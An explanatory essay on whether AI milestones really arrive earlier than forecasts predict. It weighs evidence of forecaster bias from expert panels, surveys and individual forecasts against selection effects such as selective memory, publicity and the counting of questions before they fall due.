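# Does AI progress really beat forecasts? Selection effects in the evidence

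## What it means for AI to beat a forecast

AI forecasting means predicting when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a given level of ability, or how likely it is to do so by a given date. A milestone is any stated achievement whose date someone can forecast. Many people who follow the field believe the early-arrival claim, which is that AI tends to reach milestones sooner than forecasters predicted. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, makes a broad version of this claim, saying that AI capabilities "have consistently surprised experts for over a decade".

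A much-cited example is AI earning a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest in which pre-university students work on six very hard problems. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025) that a Google DeepMind system had scored high enough for gold. OpenAI had published an equal result two days earlier. Both systems earned 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth (Willison, 2025).

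Three years earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had run a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in the subjects of the questions, and others were superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts, mostly on world events over months or a few years. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the superforecasters gave the olympiad result a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%.

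An event with a 2.3% chance still happens about once in 43 tries. The medal is fair evidence that 2.3% was too low for this one event, but it is weak evidence about forecasts in general, because people single it out for having been a surprise. The tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had known outcomes when the Institute reported, and on some of those technology had progressed more slowly than forecast. For the 2024 price of hydrogen from renewable electricity, the superforecasters' median estimate was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Someone who saw only the hydrogen question would conclude that these forecasters expect technology to move too fast. Some people also thought an olympiad medal was more likely than the tournament forecast implied. In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gave a similar feat a 16% chance, a figure that Paul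 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recorded in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*.

### Dates, values and probabilities

Forecasts of AI progress come in three forms, and "early" has a different meaning in each.

Some forecasts predict the date of a milestone. In March 2021 Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, opened *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), a question about the olympiad. At one point its 284 forecasters gave a median date of 2026, with a quarter of the probability before 2025 and a quarter after 2028. A milestone is early if it happens before the median date, and very early if it happens before nearly all of the range.

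Other forecasts fix the date and name a value, most often a score on a benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. SWE-Bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 software problems from real projects, and Cybench of tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. A survey of 421 people, which the AI Digest ran around the start of 2025, asked for the top scores at the end of that year. Their middle forecast for Cybench was 62% and the result was 82%, so AI was early. For SWE-Bench Verified they expected 88% and got 80.9%, so AI was late. Both pairs come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. (With a quantity that falls as technology improves, such as a price, the comparison turns round.)

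How far AI beats a forecast can depend on whether the error is measured in points or in time. In August 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd forecast a score of 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of extremely hard mathematics problems. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that the top score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% by September 2026. His forecast was therefore more than 60 points too low, but only about a year too late. Benchmark scores often climb steeply once they start to rise, so a modest error in timing can produce a very large error in points.

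The remaining kind of forecast gives a probability that something will happen by a deadline. In the AI Digest survey, respondents estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from "medium" to "high" during 2025. The median answer was 30%, and OpenAI did raise the rating. The event came early in the loose sense that most respondents had thought it would probably not happen by then. But that doesn't show 30% was too low, since events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten. Only a batch of these forecasts can show an error. If a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 30% chance and fifty of them happen, the probabilities were too low.

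### Resolution

To judge whether a forecast was early or late, someone must first decide how the question turned out, using rules set beforehand. This decision is the question's resolution. Suppose a question is whether any model will have a published score of at least 80% on some benchmark by 31 December. If a company tests a model in December, gets 82%, and publishes the score on 3 January, the question resolves "no", even though the model passed 80% before the deadline.

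Small differences in a question's wording can determine whether a result settles it. One Metaculus question on the olympiad, quoted by a commenter under *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, resolves on the date "an AI system competes well enough" on the contest's problems. The version that Metaculus opened in March 2021 requires the system to be open-source. The winning systems of July 2025 were their companies' private research models, so the most famous early arrival of that year did not settle this version. It was still open in November 2025, with a median forecast of 28 August 2026, according to a list of related questions beside one by the Metaculus user qumeric (2022).

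Some forecasting questions never get a usable answer. The AI Digest survey also asked about OpenAI's risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025, and the organisers could not resolve the question either way. Later counts of hits and misses include only the questions that were resolved.

### Medians and percentiles

The middle forecasts above are medians. A single forecaster's median is the date or value they think AI progress is equally likely to beat or miss. A group's median is the middle answer. If five people expect a milestone in 2026, 2027, 2029, 2033 and 2060, the median is 2029, but the average is 2035 because the 2060 answer makes it much later. If the milestone arrived in 2031, it would be later than the median forecast but earlier than the average.

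A median is also different from the single most likely course of events. As Todd points out, *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress, showed the course its writers thought most likely, which was faster than their median. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of its pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. This doesn't show that progress was slower than their median forecast.

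Comparing an outcome with a forecast's median shows only whether it came early or late. The outcome percentile also shows how far off the forecast was, relative to the uncertainty the forecaster stated. It is the percentile of the forecaster's stated range at which the real result fell. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at the AI evaluation group METR, forecast the longest time horizon that AI would reach on software tasks by the end of the year. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, in this case 50%. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40, so a result of 40 hours would have an outcome percentile of about 80. By March Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, was guessing that the real figure would pass 100 hours,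 well above the 80th percentile of the January forecast.

That example also shows that an outcome's percentile in a forecast can be no more precise than the measurement of the outcome. METR's estimate for the leading model at the time was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval was wider than the gap between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles for a model ten months away.

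Percentiles make it possible to test whether forecasts are fair. A forecaster who sets a 10th percentile expects one result in ten to fall below it, and the other percentiles work the same way. If the forecasts are right, then out of a hundred results, about ten will fall below the 10th percentile, about ten between the 10th and 20th, and so on. About half will beat the median, and about ten will land above the 90th percentile and look startling, even though the forecaster did nothing wrong. Fair forecasts therefore produce many early arrivals, including a good number of very early ones. Early arrivals count against the forecasters only if there are more of them than the percentiles imply.

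Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, ran this test on 69 questions that had resolved unambiguously, out of 111 in a tournament that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned. With all the questions pooled, the percentiles did not differ significantly from an even spread, but within categories they did. Benchmark scores came in above the forecasts, while computing power and counts of new research papers came in below, and such opposite deviations can cancel when the questions are pooled.

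Forecasting questions about the same year are not independent, because one model release can make many forecasts look too slow at once. When OpenAI's o3 appeared in December 2024, the top score rose from 2% to 24% on FrontierMath and from 55% to 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified. Twenty milestones reached earlier than forecast in a single year may therefore amount to only two or three separate pieces of evidence.

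### The Brier score

For probability forecasts the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurred and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) gives scores of 0.146 for the combined forecasts of superforecasters and 0.195 for those of ordinary tournament forecasters. On the olympiad question, where the event happened, the superforecasters' 2.3% scores 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% scores 0.84.

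The Brier score measures the size of forecasting errors but not their direction. If five out of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each event a 20% chance scores 0.34, and so does one who gave each an 80% chance, even though the first expected too few events and the second too many. A poor Brier score on AI questions therefore does not show that AI beat the forecasts.

### Bias or selection

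The early-arrival claim says that AI progress tends to come sooner than forecast. A record of forecasts can show mostly early arrivals for two different reasons. One is forecast bias, a consistent error in one direction across all the forecasts made, including those nobody mentions afterwards. The other is a selection effect, a pattern produced by how cases came to be counted rather than by the cases themselves.

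Suppose a forecaster gives median dates for 100 milestones. If the forecaster is unbiased, about 50 arrive before their dates and 50 after. If the forecaster is biased towards slow progress, perhaps 80 arrive before and 20 after. A journalist then writes an article about the 20 most striking early arrivals. The article can be the same in both cases. To distinguish them, a reader would need to know about the 80 milestones the journalist left out, and adding more early arrivals to the article would not help. Bias and selection can also occur together, in which case the choice of examples makes a real bias look larger than it is.

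At least four selection effects may distort the evidence on AI progress. Researchers often build new tests out of tasks that current models fail, so scores start near the bottom and have little room to fall. People remember the surprises and forget the forecasts after which nothing much happened. AI companies announce the contests their systems do well in and can keep quiet about the others. A large share of forecast questions concern checkable tasks, whose results someone can quickly and easily mark right or wrong, and AI may be improving faster on these tasks than on others.

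Selection can also make AI look slow. In *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, AI Forecast Ledger collects what it considers the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026, it had settled five of its eleven predictions. Four had failed, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code and would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The one that came true was that AI would win a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad. The collection is too small to prove anything about forecasts in general, but its only successful prediction is the same event that exemplifies forecasters' excessive caution in another record.

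### Why the answer matters

People cite AI milestones that arrived earlier than forecast as a reason to expect the remaining ones early too. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their dates for the full automation of coding earlier, in Kokotajlo's case from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. They also relied on measured trends. The looser argument, that the remaining milestones will come early because everything so far has, depends entirely on the record of past forecasts. Moving every date earlier makes sense if forecasters have a lasting bias toward late dates, but it would introduce a bias if the record shows early arrivals only because of how people compiled it.

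There are three competing views of the record. The first is that forecasters expected progress to be too slow, which Todd holds was true of almost everyone over the 18 months to October 2026. The second is that the record is selective, and that milestones reached early would look much less remarkable alongside all the forecasts nobody talks about. The third is that AI is ahead of forecasts mainly on tasks that are easy to check. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expressed a version of this view, which Epoch AI quoted in looking back on 2025, when he said that models were becoming more impressive as fast as the optimists predicted, "but more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict".

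## The view that forecasters were too slow

People who hold this view think forecast bias explains most of the early arrivals. They argue that nearly every kind of forecaster expected too little of AI, and that this would be true even if nobody had picked out the most striking cases. Todd makes this argument in his review of the 18 months to October 2026. He finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Mostly, only the leaders of AI companies expected too much, and not by a lot. Someone who assumed that anything they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

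Todd includes himself among the forecasters who were too slow. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, would arrive by 2030. Many readers accused him of believing company hype. The article also estimated what AI would be able to do by the end of 2026 if existing trends continued. He now thinks that about three of those estimates were on track and three or four were too slow.

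Todd gives two main reasons for his mistakes. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last. He often forecast about halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. When a score has just doubled from 2% to 4%, someone who expects equal gains in percentage points would predict 6% next, but if the score keeps doubling, it will reach 8%, then 16%, then 32%. Both mistakes would make a forecaster underestimate progress on many questions at once. Todd says he had corrected them by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

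### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Much of Todd's evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys that the Forecasting Research Institute began in June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, prominent economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also has 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Todd joined in August 2025.

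For most quantities, such as a benchmark score at the end of 2030, each person gives 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The Institute reports the median of the 50th percentiles in each group. An expert median of 75% therefore means that half the experts had a central estimate below 75%, but it doesn't show how unsure each expert was. Murphy and colleagues estimate that about half of the total variation in the forecasts came from individual experts' uncertainty and the other half from disagreement between experts.

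The table shows the groups' medians beside the outcomes. Todd's forecasts have a separate column because he expected faster progress than most of the panel.

| Question | Group medians | Todd's own forecast | Outcome so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | Experts 75%, public 50%, by 2030 | 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard) score | Experts 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 23% by end of 2026 | 33% or 53% around the end of 2025 |
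| 80% time horizon at end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026 |
| Annualised AI revenue at end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion (OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem | Experts 60% by 2040, including substantial help from AI | 7% by December 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |

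FrontierMath is the clearest miss. The experts' median forecast for 2030 was 75%, and only 23% of them expected a score of 90% or more by then. AI passed both 75% and 90% about four years early. But respondents to the AI Digest survey were nearly right about this benchmark. Around the start of 2025, their median forecast for the end of that year was 40%, and Epoch AI gives the result as 40.7%. In August 2025, Todd forecast a lower score for the end of 2026 than those respondents had forecast for the end of 2025.

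LiveCodeBench Pro tests models on difficult programming problems. In November and December 2025, the experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the top score on the benchmark's hard problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. Todd gives a higher figure, 53%, for the end of 2025. By either figure, AI reached the level the experts expected for 2030 about five years early.

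The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A commenter under the Institute's post pointed out that the hard set in use had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. When the Institute asked the question, each of the top four models had solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' 14% corresponds to about two problems and Todd's 53% to eight. On a set this small, a forecast is off by 20 percentage points if a model solves three more problems than expected.

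The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Its question about time horizons required an 80% success rate instead of 50%. When the survey opened, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours, and the panel expected it to roughly double by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the horizon had doubled in under three weeks. That result beat only the public's median forecast of 3 hours. It was slightly below the experts' 3.4 and the superforecasters' 3.5, with more than seven months left for AI to pass them.

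On this benchmark the superforecasters expected the fastest progress, whereas Todd's ranking would suggest they were the slowest group. Their median date for the 80% horizon reaching eight hours was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. Across the panel's early questions, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between superforecasters and experts, with the superforecasters expecting slightly less progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, which scored the 2022 tournament, also found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

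Todd also says that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, when the real figure was 5.7%. Part of this gap may come from the baseline the panel received. The corresponding LEAP question was about the share of US work hours, and Murphy and colleagues report that it gave respondents a baseline of 2%, from an early version of an economics paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, with a midpoint of 4.1%. Someone who started from 2% and forecast 4% was expecting AI use to double. If the 5.7% is comparable with the revised baseline, use grew by about 40%, so that forecaster overestimated growth even though the 4% forecast was too low.

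Panel members have, on average, raised their expectations of AI. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, the Institute asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. A steady drift in one direction would be a sign of bias, because an unbiased forecaster should revise upward about as often as downward over the long run. These results show only one revision, which is little evidence of a drift. About three-quarters of the respondents moved by no more than one level, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

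### The Millennium Prize problems

Todd's most extreme example comes from mathematics. A December 2024 survey asked over 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences to predict when AI would reach various milestones. Their median date for AI to solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each, and mathematicians had solved one before 2026.

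In September 2026 an OpenAI system solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Quanta Magazine reported that the proof had passed a formal check in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The survey's median date was therefore about 28 years too late.

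The exact wording of the question makes little difference to that verdict. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 round of the same survey, in which respondents estimated when it would be feasible for AI to solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium problem. Feasible meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it in less than a year if it chose to. The milestone may therefore have come before September 2026, since a task can be feasible before anyone completes it. The question uses the plural "problems", and AI has now solved two of Millennium rank. Someone could argue that AI did not solve the Riemann hypothesis alone, because Alpöge guided Claude's approach for much of the work, but Quanta credits an AI model with arriving at the Navier–Stokes proof.

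The 2054 date is less reliable than it looks, for reasons that apply to the whole survey. In 2023, each respondent answered questions about only four of the 39 tasks, so about 250 of the 2,778 respondents judged each task. If the 2024 round divided the tasks the same way, the 2054 date is based on roughly a hundred people's answers.

The wording of a survey question also strongly affects the forecast. Half the respondents in 2023 named the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half gave the probability that it would happen by a given year. The median forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 17 years with the first method and 34 with the second. But halving the 30 years that the 2024 respondents expected for the mathematics problem would still put it at about 2039, and no plausible adjustment for wording would bring it near 2026.

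Choosing this question from the list, however, exaggerates the general error. In the 2023 round, respondents expected the task to take 27 years, the longest of all 39 tasks. AI can beat a forecast by more years when the forecast date is further away, and this example drew attention after AI had done the task. Respondents also expected AI to be able to physically install the electrical wiring in a new home in 17 years, and it is too early to know whether that forecast is too slow or too fast.

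The LEAP experts were closer. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium problem by 2040. The event happened, so they were right to put the chance above 50%, but their forecast still implied a much later date. If the chance is the same every year, 60% over 15 years is about 6% a year, so a solution within roughly a year of the forecast would have been a considerable surprise. The experts also disagreed widely, with a quarter above 81% and a quarter below 30%. Todd's own forecast of 7% by December 2027 has a Brier score of 0.86, close to the worst possible score of 1. He says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new mathematical ideas.

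Todd writes that almost no one predicted the progress in mathematics, and names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who did. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Others also expected fast progress. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter than either survey, since it requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Its 17 forecasters still gave a median date of December 2035, almost two decades before the researchers' date, and a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030. On a small play-money market, *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem*, traders put 55% on the years 2025 to 2029 before any of the six remaining problems had been solved.

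In 2020 Christian Szegedy, an AI researcher, estimated that computers would surpass people at proving theorems by 2030, reasoning that they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), an article on AI in mathematics, says that people thought he was joking because he had extrapolated from two data points, and that his estimate now looks conservative. Szegedy, Schmidt and the market traders show that the researchers' median was far from the only view, but these cases, too, can be picked out in hindsight, so they don't show that forecasters in general predicted the proofs.

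A forecast question that waits for the Clay Mathematics Institute to award a Millennium Prize could count AI as late, or never resolve, even though a computer has checked OpenAI's solution. The institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in an approved academic outlet and withstood at least two years of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*. OpenAI also does not intend to seek the prize for its proof.

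### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Surveys often collect quick answers from busy people, but those who think forecasts are biased can also cite a much more careful forecast that seemed too low almost at once. On 14 January 2026, Cotra forecast the 50% time horizon at the end of the year. The leading model then, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent growth seemed faster, so Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours.

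Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours. By 5 March, seven weeks after making the forecast, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks in December. One doubling in ten months would be enough to reach the forecast's median of 24 hours.

How far off the January forecast was depends on where the true figure lay within METR's interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the historical rate, horizons roughly triple in ten months. A 12-hour horizon would grow to about 35 hours by December, between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40. A 5.3-hour horizon would grow to about 16, close to the 20th percentile, and a 66-hour horizon to almost 200. The measurement alone could not show whether the forecast was too low. The interval was so wide because METR had few very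 long tasks, and for many of those it had guessed how long a person would need instead of measuring it.

Cotra also had evidence that did not depend on the exact estimate. METR's test included 19 tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. Outside the test, AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that turns code into machine instructions), projects that would take a person working alone many weeks or months. Those projects had unusually precise specifications, and Cotra thought agents could already do more than a hundred hours of that kind of work. Cotra's new guess of a time horizon over 100 hours was for METR's ordinary tasks, but Cotra doubted that METR could build enough long tasks to measure it. If it can't, nobody will be able to calculate a proper outcome percentile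 for the January forecast.

### Do these cases answer the charge of selection?

Todd's evidence supports a reply to the objection that people retell the milestones AI reached earlier than forecast and forget the ones it reached late. The forecasters answered questions written before anyone knew the outcomes, both AI revenue and benchmark scores beat expectations, and even forecasters known for expecting fast progress underestimated it.

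The claim about the questions is true of LEAP, the researcher survey and Cotra's forecast. This rules out the worst kind of selection, in which someone sees a surprising result and then looks for a sceptic to set beside it, but a reviewer can still choose among the questions afterwards. Todd seems to have avoided this with his own numerical panel forecasts, since he reports both the three outcomes that fell within his stated interval and the two that were far above it. But five forecasts are very few, and both misses concerned benchmarks in mathematics and programming, which the same new models could have pushed up together. By contrast, the Millennium question stands out from its survey list only now that AI has solved two of the problems. Schmidt's prediction also became notable after the event.

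Scoring forecasts before they fall due also makes forecasters look slower than they were. The top score on a fixed benchmark can rise but never fall, so a forecast of 32% for December 2026 can prove too low in 2025, but a forecast can't prove too high until December 2026 arrives. Todd was writing in October 2026 about questions that mostly ended that December or later, so his review was bound to find more forecasts that were too slow than too fast. The FrontierMath forecasts were still too low, since AI has already beaten them by a wide margin. But a tally of misses in October would overstate forecasters' bias toward predicting slow progress, because the LEAP experts' forecasts for 2030, such as driverless cars providing 20% of US ride-hailing trips, could still turn out to be too high.

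Revenue is better evidence than another benchmark would be, because it depends on customers rather than test designers. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, but the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. *AI 2027*, the scenario of very rapid progress, had its largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion. But Todd's own median for the leading AI companies was $225 billion by the end of the year, and he says this is the one forecast where he may have been too optimistic. Someone who believed in fast progress could therefore overestimate revenue. And although *AI 2027* was too low on revenue, most of its other numbers ran ahead of events.

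*AI 2027* is the main evidence against the claim that even bullish forecasters were too slow. Todd says the world has moved 70 to 90% as fast as the scenario described, and Lifland and Kokotajlo's estimates were at or below the lower end of that range. More recent evidence favors the claim. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) discuss METR's estimate that AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. They calculate that this puts AI's contribution to research five months ahead of the scenario, and call it "very unexpected".

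In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of that team, had given a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would arrive before 2029. By November the whole team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This change is good evidence that AI surprised some of the boldest forecasters. It does not show that their earlier dates were wrong, because the milestone has not happened and METR's estimate is rough. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anywhere from 1.3 to three times.

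Todd's favourable verdict on company leaders is also hard to test. Under his rule, something predicted to happen in six months can take up to 18 months, so the prediction can count as a near miss for a year after its deadline. According to Murphy and colleagues, leaders of the main AI laboratories predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, and most of that period is still to come. Todd also based the rule on the 18-month period it describes, so it would need to work on new predictions before anyone could rely on it.

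Forecasters did better on the wider economy. Most expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd reports that it has had none. He had agreed with them, writing in March 2025 that most of the economy would probably carry on much as normal for a while. This success complicates his account of their errors, because they expected these modest effects from much weaker AI than what arrived. They underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they may also have overestimated how quickly a given level of ability would change the economy.

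## The view that the record has been filtered

AI would seem to beat even unbiased forecasts if people heard more about milestones that arrived early than about those that arrived late, and a milestone that is a year overdue doesn't make the news.

Few people make this argument in full about forecasts. The mathematician Terence Tao comes closest, though he was writing about how often AI tools succeed. In a January post, Tao (2026) pointed out that people and companies whose AI tools get nowhere on an open problem have little reason to say so, and that reports of failure are less likely to go viral than reports of success. In August, he wrote in *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao 2026) that much of the public evidence suffers from "severe reporting bias". Applying this to forecasts also requires working out how missing failures and missing late arrivals would distort the comparison between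 forecasts and outcomes.

### Memory and publicity

Suppose again that an unbiased forecaster predicts dates for 100 milestones, and 50 arrive early and 50 late. Some years later, people remember 80% of the early arrivals and 20% of the late ones, which is 40 early and 10 late. Four-fifths of the examples they remember support the claim that milestones arrive early, although the forecasts had no bias.

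The effect is easiest to see in odds:

remembered odds of early to late = true odds × (share of early arrivals remembered ÷ share of late arrivals remembered)

Here the true odds are 1 to 1 and the ratio in brackets is 4, so the remembered odds are 4 to 1. If the forecasts had been biased, with 80 early arrivals and 20 late ones, people would remember 64 early and 4 late, or odds of 16 to 1. A reader who knew the ratio could divide the remembered odds by it to get the true odds. Without the ratio, a reader can't tell from a record of 4 to 1 whether the forecasts were unbiased and remembered selectively or biased and remembered perfectly.

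Selective memory can also make forecast errors look bigger. Even when forecasts are fair, about ten in every hundred events will arrive very early. If people talk mostly about those ten, the forecaster will seem to have been badly wrong.

The 80% and 20% are only illustrations, and psychological research doesn't establish the real figures. People often remember an event better when it goes against their expectations, which would favour spectacular failures as well as very early arrivals. But hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once you know it, can make surprising events seem less surprising. In an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth published in 1975, people estimated the chances of various outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. When later asked to recall their estimates, they tended to overstate the probabilities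 they had given to events they believed had happened. Someone who gave AI a 10% chance of an olympiad gold medal might similarly remember giving it 30%, and so forget how surprising the medal was.

Written forecasts protect against hindsight bias, because anyone can look up the number, but not against selective quotation. Superforecasters put both their olympiad and hydrogen forecasts in writing, but someone arguing that AI progress beats forecasts has a reason to quote only the olympiad one.

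### Milestones that are not due yet

A record can mislead even if nobody forgets or hides anything. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 milestones a 20% chance of happening by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by the end of 2031. If the forecasts are well calibrated, about 20 milestones will have happened by the end of 2026, all at least five years ahead of their median dates. A count at that point will find no late milestones, because none of the rest can be late until 2032.

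The bias from this truncation shrinks slowly. By the end of 2031, 50 milestones will have come early and the other 50 will be overdue. But people usually list things that have happened, which leaves out the milestones that are still overdue. If 70 milestones have happened by the end of 2036, ten years after the first count, the list will contain 50 early arrivals and 20 late ones. So 71% of its entries will be early, even though the forecasts were fair.

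The fair test compares the number of milestones that have happened with the number the forecaster expected by that date. The expected number is the sum of the probabilities, in this case 100 × 20% = 20. If 20 milestones have happened, the forecasts look about right, even if each one seems early. If 35 have, the forecasts were probably too late, and if only 8 have, they were probably too early. The test requires the whole list of milestones and a probability for the date of the count, which a median alone doesn't give. A 2016 survey of AI researchers, which covered 32 milestones, allows this comparison.

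The strength of the evidence from a count of 35 depends on whether the milestones are independent. If they are, the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 4, and 35 is almost four standard deviations above the expected number. But if the milestones came in blocks of five, with a single new model reaching all five or none, the standard deviation would be about 9. A count of 35 would then be less than two standard deviations above the expected number, which would be suggestive but far from conclusive.

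In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts with which to check its methods. They also found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all shifted toward earlier dates, and they think this agreement strengthens the evidence for earlier dates. Filtering could explain some of the shift, since survey respondents and traders read the same news of AI successes. It is a weaker explanation for models that project trends in hardware and investment.

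### Attempts and successes on the Erdős problems

Publicity is easier to study than memory, because a few research teams have recorded their failures along with their successes. The best cases come from questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,100 of them and marks each as open or solved.

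In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. The post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised. The misunderstanding came from the word "open". *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) describes the work more carefully and explains that "open" roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution without finding one. At the end of October, 685 of the 1,105 problems were labelled open.

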